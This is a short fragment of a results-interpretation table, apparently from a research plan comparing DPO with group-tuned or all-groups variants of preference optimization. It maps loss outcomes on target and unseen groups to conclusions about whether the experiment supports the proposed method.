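| Lower than DPO's | Higher than for DPO, but no higher than for tuned or balanced DPO | A simpler method is enough |
| Lower than DPO's | Unchanged, while the loss on unseen groups falls | The model is less confident in its errors but makes as many |
| Any result | The same for DPO and the all-groups model | The test has no gap to close, because the target's preferences are already well served or conflict with the others' |
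| No lower than DPO's | No higher than for DPO | The experiment doesn't support either claim |
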